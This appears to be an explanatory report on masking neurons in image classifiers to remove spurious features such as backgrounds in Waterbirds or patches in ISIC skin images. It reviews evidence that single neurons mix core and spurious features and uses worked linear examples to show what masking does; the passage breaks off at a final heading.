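# Masking neurons to remove spurious features when a neuron also carries core features

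## What does it mean to remove a spurious feature by masking neurons?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, adjusting its weights until its answers agree with the labels, without specifying which properties of a picture it should use. If most photographs of cows show green pasture, then pasture predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the animal does, and a network trained on those photographs may fail to recognize a cow on a beach. One proposed repair is to find the neurons that respond to pasture and switch them off, which researchers call masking or pruning. This avoids harming the classifier in other ways only if those neurons carry no other information it needs.

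### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property of the input that makes the label correct. For a picture labelled "waterbird", that is the shape of the bird. A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, such as the lake behind the bird. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core attributes as those that are always part of the object, and spurious ones as those that merely tend to appear alongside it, as fingers do in pictures of plasters. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) defines a spurious feature as one that is statistically informative about the label but has no causal relation to it. The two definitions agree for birds and lakes. Both also depend on the task, so the bird would be the spurious feature if the task were to name the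 background.

Ordinary training has no reason to prefer one kind to the other. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. Training encourages the network to use any property of the image that lowers the average penalty. A background that matches the label in 95 of 100 images lowers it a great deal, and backgrounds are often easier to learn than the shapes of birds. The bird's shape also lowers it, particularly on the five images in 100 where the background suggests the wrong label. So we should expect a trained network to use both.

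### Waterbirds and ISIC

Two datasets recur in the work on masking. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

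The second comes from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a collection of photographs of skin lesions. The task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Many of the benign images show large coloured patches stuck to the skin beside the lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the patches to a study of moles in children that placed them next to healthy lesions. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used the archive to test a method for making a network ignore the patches, and later papers adopted their set-up.

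A group is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Each dataset has two labels and two values, so it has four groups. The counts here come from Le and colleagues, and counts in other papers differ by a few images.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,518 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 185 | 2,255 |
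| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 55 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,037 | 642 |
| ISIC | Benign, no patch | 6,314 | 3,158 |
| ISIC | Benign, patch | 5,526 | 2,763 |
| ISIC | Malignant, no patch | 1,571 | 821 |
| ISIC | Malignant, patch | 0 | 821 |

The minority groups are those that break the usual link between label and spurious feature: landbirds on water, waterbirds on land, and malignant lesions with a patch. The ISIC archive has no images in the last group, and *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers have traditionally worked with only three ISIC groups. Le and colleagues made the fourth by inserting patches into malignant test images.

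When Nauta and colleagues tested a standard classifier with the same kind of insertion, the share of malignant lesions it detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. They then trained a second classifier on images in which they had painted skin over every patch, so it had no patches to learn from. Its detection rate also fell when they inserted patches, from 83.9% to 51.2%. One explanation they offer is that the patches were unlike anything in its training data. Low accuracy on malignant images with inserted patches is therefore good evidence of a learned shortcut, but the shortcut probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

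Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on. Suppose a test set has 70 landbirds on land, 5 landbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land and 20 waterbirds on water, and a classifier gets 69, 4, 2 and 19 of them right. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but it gets only 2 of the 5 waterbirds on land right, so its worst-group accuracy is 40%. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a network on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. The network had fitted the few minority examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

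Average accuracies in this literature are not fully comparable. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, which keeps the average high. Le and colleagues report only 88% for a network of the same type, apparently because they weight every image in the balanced test set equally. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weighting.

### Both features end up in the network

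A network can have a worst-group accuracy of 60% and still have learned a lot about birds, if the background outweighs that information. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed this on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. With 95% of training birds on the matching background, worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. Even a network trained with no minority examples went from 38.4% to 94%.

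Masking depends on this result, since removing evidence of the background helps only if evidence of the bird remains. But the result doesn't always hold. Kirichenko and colleagues also built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the spurious feature and a harder picture in the bottom half as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear classifier could still recover the core feature from the network's activations when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not with high accuracy when it showed a car or a truck. Masking a spurious feature that is perfectly predictive and far simpler than the core feature may therefore leave little information about the core feature to classify with.

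### Neurons, the last layer and masking

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The first and much larger part, the feature extractor, turns an image into a list of $d$ numbers $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, the activation vector. Each coordinate $z_i$ is the activation of one neuron, also called a unit. For the ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi examined, $d$ is 2,048. The second part, the last layer, computes a score for each class $k$ as a weighted sum:

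$$s_k = b_k + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{k,i}\, z_i$$

The weight $w_{k,i}$ connects neuron $i$ to class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The model predicts the class with the highest score. Because the score is a sum, the product $w_{k,i} z_i$ is neuron $i$'s contribution to the score for class $k$ on that image. Singla and Feizi use the average of this product to pick the neurons that matter most for a class.

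Masking neuron $j$ removes its contribution. Le and colleagues do this by setting every weight that leaves the neuron, $w_{k,j}$ for all classes $k$, to zero. Setting the activation $z_j$ to zero has the same effect on the scores. A third option is to fix the activation at a constant, such as its average over the training images. The neuron then adds the same amount to a given class's score for every image, so it cannot help distinguish between images, but the scores stay closer to their usual level than they would with zeroing.

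A made-up network with two neurons shows the intended effect. Neuron 1 has activation 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. Neuron 2 has activation 1 for a land background and 0 for water. With two classes only the difference between their scores matters, so let the network answer "waterbird" whenever

$$4z_1 - 5z_2 - 1 > 0.$$

The network outputs 3 for a waterbird on water, which is correct, but −2 for a waterbird on land, which is wrong, because the background outweighs the bird. Its outputs for landbirds are −1 on water and −6 on land, both correct because they are negative. With neuron 2 masked, the network outputs 3 for every waterbird and −1 for every landbird, so it classifies all four groups correctly without new training or changes to any other weight.

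The example works because the background has its own neuron. Work on spurious features has often assumed something similar. Singla and Feizi took the five most important neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes, showed crowd workers the images that activated each neuron most strongly, and asked whether the highlighted region belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. They labeled each neuron core or spurious for that class by majority vote, and 160 of the 1,160 cases came out spurious. They had no label for a neuron that was both. They also used a network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, because earlier work had found the neurons of such networks easier to interpret. Even a clean division in that network would therefore not necessarily hold in ordinary classifiers.

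### Neurons that carry more than one feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal classifier in which each neuron fires only for one specific visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Some neurons come close to this, but many do not. A neuron that responds to more than one feature is polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron in a language model that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Polysemantic neurons are a problem for masking when their features include at least one core and one spurious feature. This report calls them mixed neurons. Le and colleagues report that some last-layer neurons in their ISIC classifier are mixed, focusing on the lesion in some images and on the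 patch in others.

One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer then has more features than neurons, so some neurons must help represent several features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers trained one small model to store five features in two dimensions and varied how sparse the features were, meaning how rarely each was present. Sparse features can share dimensions with little interference because two of them rarely appear in the same input. A later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), adds that a feature stored this way is useful only to the extent that its value can be recovered despite the remaining interference.

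It is less clear how far superposition explains a neuron that mixes bird and background. The argument depends on features being sparse, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats rare features as the natural candidates for sharing, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own. The background in Waterbirds is not rare, since every image has one.

Superposition is not needed for mixing, however. A feature can correspond to a direction in activation space, a particular combination of many neurons, and that direction need not line up with any single neuron. Take two neurons and two features, the bird $c$ and the background $s$, and suppose the network has learned

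$$z_1 = c + s, \qquad z_2 = c - s.$$

Both neurons are mixed even though nothing is in superposition, since there are as many neurons as features. Half the sum of the two activations gives the bird exactly, and half the difference gives the background. The features are perfectly separate as directions, but no single neuron carries only the background, so there is none to mask. Some researchers therefore try to separate the features before masking, for example with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite the activations as a few active units out of a larger set.

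The other common approach changes only how the last layer combines the neurons. In Kirichenko and colleagues' version, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), they first train the whole network as usual on the unbalanced data. Then they freeze the feature extractor, discard the last layer, and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set in which all groups are equally large. They build this set by keeping every example of the smallest group in the validation data and drawing equally many from each of the others. They repeat the fit on ten random draws and average the weights. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, so DFR can drop neurons much as masking does, but it also adjusts the weights of those it keeps. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. DFR needs examples with known group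 labels, and someone must have identified the spurious feature beforehand to supply them.

Masking without retraining has no such second step. The remaining neurons keep the weights they learned in ordinary training, which suited a network in which the masked neuron was still active. If that neuron responded only to the background, masking it repairs the network, as in the two-neuron example. If it also responded to the bird, masking it also removes an unknown amount of the evidence for the right answer.

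## What evidence shows that single neurons mix core and spurious features?

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) gave an early report of mixed neurons. They trained a ResNet-50 on ISIC and then retrained its last layer with DFR, which set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on average. To see what the dropped and retained neurons responded to, they drew heatmaps for single neurons. In a ResNet, the activation of a last-layer neuron is the average of a coarse grid of values, one for each region of the image. Stretching that grid over the image shows which regions the activation comes from.

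Le and colleagues describe three types of neuron. Spurious-only neurons, which they found among those DFR had dropped, respond to the coloured patch or to something else irrelevant, such as bare skin or the image border, and very little to the lesion. Core-only neurons, which they found among those to which DFR gave large weights, respond to the lesion even when a patch is present. Mixed neurons, some of which DFR also kept, respond to the centre of the lesion when the image shows only a lesion, but their heatmaps move to the patch when there is one.

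The evidence for this was a few heatmaps, which showed one neuron of each type on two images from each group. Le and colleagues did not say how many neurons belonged to each type, and they did not rule out that the heatmaps were inaccurate. A heatmap that moves to the patch also doesn't measure how much the prediction changed. Inserting a patch barely changed this network's accuracy on malignant lesions, which was 64.4% without a patch and 65.0% with one. Either the mixed neurons had little influence on the result or other neurons offset them.

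### Scoring every neuron

In 2025 Le and colleagues replaced hand-picked examples with a number for each neuron, the neuron spurious score, which they also used to choose neurons to mask. It requires a map $m_j$ of each image $j$, with a 1 for every pixel in the spurious region and a 0 elsewhere. For neuron $i$ they produce a heatmap with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which regions an activation depends on. They keep only the part of the heatmap above a threshold, which gives a second map $b_{ij}$ of ones and zeros. The score, written here as $r_i$, is

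$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\sum b_{ij} \odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication of the two maps, and the inner sums run over pixels. The fraction is the share of the highlighted area that falls on the spurious region. If a neuron's heatmap highlights 200 pixels and 60 of them are in the spurious region, the fraction for that image is 0.3. The score is the average of this fraction over $N$ images.

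Le and colleagues calculated the score on 50 training images for a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. This network did depend on patches, since its accuracy on malignant lesions was 57% without a patch and 37% with one. Its neurons' scores on ISIC ranged from 0 to 0.8 and averaged 0.40. Le and colleagues call a score below 0.2 low and a score above 0.7 high. In their examples, the heatmaps of low-scoring neurons stay on the lesion and those of high-scoring neurons stay on the patch. The heatmaps of neurons in between shift between lesion and patch depending on the image, and a large proportion of the neurons fall in this middle range. On Waterbirds the scores ran from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so almost every neuron would be in the middle by the same cut-offs.

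A middling score is weaker evidence of mixing than these examples suggest, because it is an average over images. A neuron scores 0.4 if its heatmap covers only the patch in 40% of the images and only the lesion in the rest, which suggests that it responds to both features. But it also scores 0.4 if its heatmap is always one large blob with 40% of its area on the patch, which could happen because the heatmap is imprecise.

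The scores also depend on the choice of images. Le and colleagues describe the 50 images as random training samples, but only 41% of the ISIC training images contain patches, and an image without a patch contributes 0. With a representative sample, no neuron could score much above 0.41. Some neurons reached 0.8, so most of the 50 images must have contained patches. Since every training image with a patch is benign, the ISIC scores provide little evidence about how these neurons respond to malignant lesions.

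Scores from the two datasets are also hard to compare. The spurious region in ISIC is a patch beside the lesion, while in Waterbirds it is everything except the bird. The formula doesn't adjust for the region's size, so a neuron whose heatmap covered the whole picture evenly would get a score equal to the fraction of the picture that the spurious region covers.

A neuron with a low score may still carry spurious features. Le and colleagues show a neuron whose heatmap seems to follow the edge of the patch but barely overlaps it, so the formula gives the neuron a low score even though it probably responds to the patch.

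### Vision transformers

The networks discussed so far are convolutional, meaning they process an image by combining information from small neighbouring regions. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square tiles and uses components called attention heads to share information between all of them. Le and colleagues scored the last-layer neurons of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and found averages of only 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds. The scores were also close together, so no group of neurons stood out as clearly spurious.

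Despite these low scores, the transformer probably relied on the spurious patches more than the ResNet-18 did, since its accuracy in the worst ISIC group was 16%, against the ResNet's 37%. Le and colleagues suggest that attention spreads each neuron's response across the whole image. That would explain the ISIC scores, since only a small part of a widely spread heatmap falls on the patch. It explains the Waterbirds scores less well, because a widely spread heatmap should score high if the background covers most of the picture, and 0.14 is very low. Some of the low scores may come from neurons that highlight nothing, since they also score 0.

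They also looked at attention inside the transformer. In an ISIC example, they measured which other tiles each attention head drew on when processing a tile that showed part of the lesion. Several heads in one layer drew heavily on the coloured patch. Information about the lesion and the patch can therefore mix long before the last layer, so a last-layer neuron may receive it already combined.

### Testing whether features line up with neurons

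The same three researchers wrote both of these papers, and their clearest examples of mixed neurons all come from ISIC. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) ran an independent test on Waterbirds in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*. They used three networks that other researchers had trained on other images: ResNet-50, a second convolutional network (RegNetY), and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They left the networks unchanged and fitted a new linear classifier on the activations.

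First they scored each neuron by whether it depended more on the bird or on the background. A segmentation program marked the bird in each training image. A method called Integrated Gradients then estimated how much each pixel contributed to the neuron's activation, by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. For neuron $i$ and image $x$, the score is

$$t_i(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p \,\in\, \text{bird}} |a_i(p)| \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{p \,\in\, \text{background}} |a_i(p)|$$

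where $a_i(p)$ is the contribution of pixel $p$. They average this over the training set. Darbinyan and colleagues call the result "spuriousness", but a high value means that the neuron depends more on the bird. Because each term is an average per pixel, a large background doesn't raise or lower the score just by being large.

They then trained a linear classifier on only the $N$ highest-scoring neurons. With the top 100 neurons of ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.7%. Keeping only the top neurons also helped with RegNetY, but it reduced accuracy with DINOv2, where the scores differed less from neuron to neuron.

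Choosing among the neurons of ResNet-50 helps, so they are not all equally mixed. But selecting neurons closed only about a third of the gap to a linear classifier that used every neuron and was trained on data with balanced backgrounds, which reached 82.9%. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from background information in the selected neurons or bird information in the discarded ones, though balanced training data would help in any case. Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that removing single neurons is not enough to remove the spurious feature, and they go on to try an autoencoder that recombines the neurons first.

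Their next experiment tested directly whether features line up with neurons. They applied a random rotation $R$ to the activation vectors, $z' = Rz$, so that each new coordinate was a weighted combination of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information. For any linear classifier with weights $w$, a matching classifier on the rotated vectors gives exactly the same scores, because

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rz) = w \cdot z.$$

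A rotation changes how the features are divided among the coordinates. Suppose one neuron carries only the bird, $z_1 = c$, and another carries only the background, $z_2 = s$. Rotating by 45 degrees turns them into $(c - s)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(c + s)/\sqrt{2}$, so no single coordinate isolates the bird any more, as in the earlier example of mixing without superposition. If the neurons had already been thoroughly mixed, a random rotation would only have replaced one set of mixtures with another, and selecting coordinates would have worked about as well as before. If rotation makes selection much worse, the original features must have been at least partly aligned with neurons.

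Rotating the activations made selection much worse for ResNet-50 and RegNetY. When Darbinyan and colleagues rotated the ResNet-50 activations and kept the top 300 coordinates, worst-group accuracy was 55.8%, lower than with all the neurons. The rotation changed little for DINOv2.

This matches the contrast that Le and colleagues found between ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. Because the two groups used different methods to attribute activations to pixels, a fault in one method is less likely to explain the contrast. However, each group tested only one transformer in this way, and DINOv2 also differs from the other two networks in its training. Integrated Gradients could also have been too noisy on DINOv2 to rank its neurons properly. In that case, selection would fail both before and after the rotation, and the comparison would look the same.

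Darbinyan and colleagues point out that some operations in a network, such as an activation function that sets negative values to zero, act on each neuron separately. These operations affect a feature carried by one neuron differently from a feature spread over many, so training can favor lining features up with individual neurons. Transformers also use these operations, but they then pass the results through another linear step that can spread them out again, which may be part of why their features are less aligned with neurons.

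### What can look like a mixed neuron

A neuron whose heatmap covers both the bird and the water might respond to each separately. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) gives the example that polysemantic neurons in image networks can respond to unrelated features such as cat faces and car fronts. The paper compares the image regions that most activate a neuron with what chance would produce, and finds more neurons with several distinct responses in a late stage of the network than in the stage before it.

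The neuron might instead have learned "waterbird on water" as a single pattern, because waterbirds and water almost always occur together in training. Or it might respond only to the bird, and the heatmap is too blurred to show this. For a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, a ResNet heatmap is based on a grid of only 7 by 7 values, and each value depends on a much wider area of the image than the square it is drawn over.

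A neuron's average activations in the four groups can distinguish these cases without a heatmap. Let $c$ be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and let $s$ be 1 for a water background and 0 for land. The table shows three idealised neurons.

| Group | Responds to the bird only, $z = c$ | Responds to each separately, $z = c + s$ | Responds to the combination, $z = cs$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 2 | 1 |
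| Waterbird on land | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three neurons are active for waterbirds on water and inactive for landbirds on land, the two large groups. They differ only on the minority groups, which make up about 5% of the Waterbirds training set, so a researcher who looks at typical training images will hardly ever see the difference.

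Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, use a measure of this kind, the class-selectivity index:

$$\text{CSI} = \rho\,\frac{\pi_{\max} - \pi_{\text{rest}}}{\pi_{\max} + \pi_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\pi_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, $\pi_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the other classes, and $\rho$ is the share of images in the top class that activate the neuron at all. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. The index is calculated on test data in which the spurious feature is no longer correlated with the label. Replacing the classes with the values of the spurious feature gives a matching bias-selectivity index.

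The neuron in the table that responds only to the bird has a class selectivity of 1 and a bias selectivity of 0. The other two neurons score 0.5 on both indices. The indices can therefore detect that a neuron depends on both features, but the four group averages are needed to show whether it responds to each separately or only to the combination. Selectivity indices are also useful where heatmaps cannot help, such as when the core feature is a digit's shape and the spurious feature is its colour, because both occupy the same pixels. Barsbey and colleagues average the index over all neurons to compare whole networks, so their results don't show how many neurons are mixed.

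The ISIC example from 2023 is fairly informative by this standard. The neuron responds to the lesion when there is no patch, so it doesn't need both to be present. When there is a patch, the neuron's heatmap moves to it instead of merely growing wider, so blur is an unlikely explanation. The neuron probably responds to both the lesion and the patch, but every ISIC image contains a lesion, so these images cannot show whether it would respond to a patch alone. The middling scores from 2025 are less informative because all three kinds of neuron could produce them. The rotation test measures how well features line up with neurons across a whole layer, and doesn't identify particular neurons as mixed.

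A second feature can also go unnoticed when researchers look only at the images that activate a unit most. Singla and Feizi used only such images when they asked crowd workers to label neurons as core or spurious. O’Mahony, Nikolov and O’Sullivan (2024) show the risk in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. They trained a small network to tell apart white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60% of the training images, the shape's position indicated its class, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

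O'Mahony and colleagues ranked images by the network's score for "square". The top six were all large squares, and nothing about them suggested that position mattered. The researchers then took six images with scores near zero. Three were not squares but were on the left, where squares usually appeared. The influence of position was visible only where the evidence from shape was weak. This experiment tested class scores, which combine many neurons, and the researchers left hidden neurons to later work. But the same thing could easily happen with a hidden neuron that responds strongly to a core feature and weakly to a spurious one, and crowd workers who saw only its top images would label it core.

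### When training keeps the features apart

Some networks do learn core and spurious features in separate neurons. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this in *Complexity Matters*, using artificial data whose inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the core feature is the product of ten of these values, which is also the label. The spurious feature is the product of four other values and matches the label in 90% of the examples. The network has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, so each neuron's weights show directly which inputs it uses, without a heatmap.

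The neurons divided into two sets. One developed large weights on the four spurious inputs early in training, and almost all of its neurons kept them. The other had no such early spike and gradually developed large weights on the ten core inputs. Qiu and colleagues found the same division with a different kind of function, where the network learns the two features at overlapping times.

Qiu and colleagues' theory explains why a neuron that has learned the spurious feature doesn't also learn the core feature. If only the spurious inputs determine whether the neuron is active, the training signal for its weight on one core input depends on the product of the other nine core inputs. That product is positive as often as it is negative, so the signal averages to zero and the weight doesn't grow. The argument assumes that the neuron's spurious weights are already much larger than its core weights,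 and that the network has already split into two parts. They say that proving the parts stay separate would be difficult.

It is less clear that single neurons mix core and spurious features in image classifiers. To test this, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 twice on balanced Waterbirds data, once to recognise the bird and once to recognise the background. The bird classifier gave substantial weights to 135 neurons and the background classifier to 72. Only 6 neurons were in both sets, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that the network has separate parts for the two features. The overlaps were similarly small on two other datasets.

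However, two random selections of 135 and 72 neurons from 2,048 would share about $135 \times 72 / 2048 \approx 4.7$ neurons on average, so an overlap of 6 is no smaller than expected by chance. The small overlap mainly reflects how few neurons each classifier used, so it is weak evidence that training had separated the features.

A neuron's weight in a retrained classifier also doesn't reliably show which features the neuron carries. For example, one neuron might respond only to the bird, $z_1 = c$, and another to both the bird and the background, $z_2 = c + s$. The bird classifier needs only $z_1$. The background classifier needs both neurons, because it has to subtract the bird from the mixture to get $s = z_2 - z_1$. Qiu and colleagues would therefore count $z_1$ as shared, although it carries only the bird, and $z_2$ as purely spurious, although it is mixed.

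When Qiu and colleagues zeroed the weights of the 6 neurons that were in both sets, the bird classifier's accuracy fell from about 91.7% to 89.0%, while the background classifier's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

The artificial data also differs from real images in ways that make separation easier. The two features never share an input, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. Also, 10% of their examples break the link between label and spurious feature, whereas no image with a patch in the ISIC training set is malignant. A neuron that responds to both a patch and a benign-looking lesion is therefore never misleading on training images with patches, so nothing in training separates the two responses. This might be why the clearest examples of mixed neurons come from ISIC. One could test this by adding different numbers of malignant images with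 patches to the training set and scoring the neurons each time.

Training on Waterbirds cannot be the only cause of mixing, though, because the networks that Darbinyan and colleagues tested were not trained on it, and their neurons still did not fully separate birds from backgrounds. Those networks may have learned a weaker version of the Waterbirds correlation from ordinary photographs, in which ducks and gulls are usually near water.

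There is also some evidence of sharing deeper in the ISIC network. In 2025 Le and colleagues froze the weights of their trained ResNet-18 and learned which connections to switch off, using training data that excluded benign images with patches. They aimed to remove connections needed only for patches. Afterwards, the network classified images with and without patches about equally well within each class, so it had largely stopped using the patch. But its accuracy on malignant lesions without patches fell from 57% to 49%, even though those images had remained in the training data. Le and colleagues conclude that the connections that carried the patch also carried information about malignant lesions. The drop is indirect evidence, since the procedure may also have removed useful connections that did not carry the patch.

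The learning rate, which controls how much each training update changes the weights, also affects how much neurons favour the core feature. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits in which the left digit determined the label and a brighter digit on the right agreed with it in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained with a larger learning rate responded more to the left digit and less to the right one. Barsbey and colleagues argue that large updates soon make the network very confident, so it makes confident mistakes on the few images where the digits disagree, and that these mistakes then dominate the training signal and push the network towards the core feature. Two networks with the same architecture and training data can therefore differ in which neurons are spurious and how mixed they are, so a researcher would have to identify which neurons to mask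 in each trained network separately.

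## What does masking a mixed neuron do to the prediction?

A simple model shows what a classifier loses when someone masks a mixed neuron. Let $c$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $s$ be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. Suppose that each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the two features plus some noise:

$$z_i = a_i c + b_i s + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $a_i$ is how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the bird and $b_i$ is how strongly it responds to the background. The neuron is mixed if neither number is zero. Let $w_i$ be the neuron's weight for "waterbird" minus its weight for "landbird". The network answers "waterbird" when the following score is positive:

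$$S = \sum_i w_i z_i = \underbrace{\Big(\sum_i w_i a_i\Big)}_{A}\, c \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(\sum_i w_i b_i\Big)}_{B}\, s \;+\; \text{noise}$$

Call $A$ the core coefficient and $B$ the spurious coefficient. Masking a set $M$ of neurons changes both:

$$A' = A - \sum_{i \in M} w_i a_i, \qquad B' = B - \sum_{i \in M} w_i b_i$$

Masking is meant to shrink $B$, but it also changes $A$ unless the core parts of the masked neurons are zero or cancel out.

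The margin for the correct answer is $A - B$ when the bird and background disagree (the minority groups) and $A + B$ when they agree (the majority groups). Masking neuron $j$ changes the first margin by $w_j(b_j - a_j)$ and the second by $-w_j(a_j + b_j)$. If $w_j$, $a_j$ and $b_j$ are all positive, masking helps the minority groups only if the neuron responds more to the background than to the bird, and it always reduces the margin in the majority groups.

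Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) use the same kind of model in *NeuronTune* to analyse their method, which masks neurons and then retrains the last layer. They allow several core and several spurious components, so their coefficients are vectors, but the calculation is the same. They concede that neurons in real networks typically combine the two kinds of feature nonlinearly.

### A constructed example

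The numbers in this example are made up, not measured in a trained network. Let there be three neurons, one that responds only to the bird, one that responds only to the background, and one that is mixed:

$$z_1 = 0.6c, \qquad z_2 = s, \qquad z_3 = 0.8c + 1.2s$$

All three weights are 1, and bird and background agree in 95% of images. The score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, whichever neurons are masked. With nothing masked, $A = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$ and $B = 1 + 1.2 = 2.2$. The margin on minority images is $1.4 - 2.2 = -0.8$, which is 1.6 standard deviations below zero, so the network gets only 5.5% of them right.

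| Last layer | $A$ | $B$ | Accuracy, bird and background agree | Accuracy, they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 1.4 | 2.2 | 100.0% | 5.5% |
| $z_2$ masked | 1.4 | 1.2 | 100.0% | 65.5% |
| $z_3$ masked | 0.6 | 1.0 | 99.9% | 21.2% |
| $z_2$ and $z_3$ masked | 0.6 | 0 | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Nothing masked, weights (1, −1.2, 1) | 1.4 | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Masking only the background neuron $z_2$ leaves the background's influence through $z_3$ intact, so the model still misclassifies a third of minority images. Masking $z_3$ as well removes that influence completely and raises minority accuracy to 88.5%. But it also removes more than half of the core coefficient, and accuracy in the majority groups falls to the same 88.5%. On data with the original 95% agreement, overall accuracy falls from 95.3% to 88.5%.

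The last row of the table changes the weight of $z_2$ from 1 to −1.2 instead of masking any neurons, and it does better in the worst group than any of the masked versions. The background then contributes $-1.2s$ through $z_2$ and $+1.2s$ through $z_3$, which cancel, while the bird's contributions through $z_1$ and $z_3$ remain.

### Cancelling the background

In this last row, $z_2$ is useful even though it contains no information about the bird. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses the term suppressors for variables that improve a prediction without being predictive themselves. Its example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can diagnose the disease better by subtracting the part of the patient's blood pressure that age explains.

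*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which one input is the signal plus a disturbance, a second input is the disturbance alone, and weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the weights for any two inputs of this kind. Applied to $z_3$ and $z_2$, they are 1.25 and −1.5:

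$$1.25\,(0.8c + 1.2s) - 1.5\,s = c$$

Masking can sharply reduce the accuracy of a last layer that works this way. With weights (1, −1.2, 1), masking $z_2$, the neuron that responds only to the background, leaves nothing to cancel the background in $z_3$, and minority accuracy falls from 99.7% to 65.5%. Masking the mixed neuron $z_3$ instead leaves the negative weight on $z_2$ with nothing to cancel, so a water background counts as evidence for a landbird, and accuracy in the majority groups falls to 11.5%. Whether masking a neuron helps therefore depends on the weights of the other neurons as well as on what the neuron responds to.

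Le and colleagues' retrained ISIC network kept some mixed neurons, but inserting patches barely changed its accuracy on malignant lesions. Cancellation might also explain this result.

### When a better last layer exists

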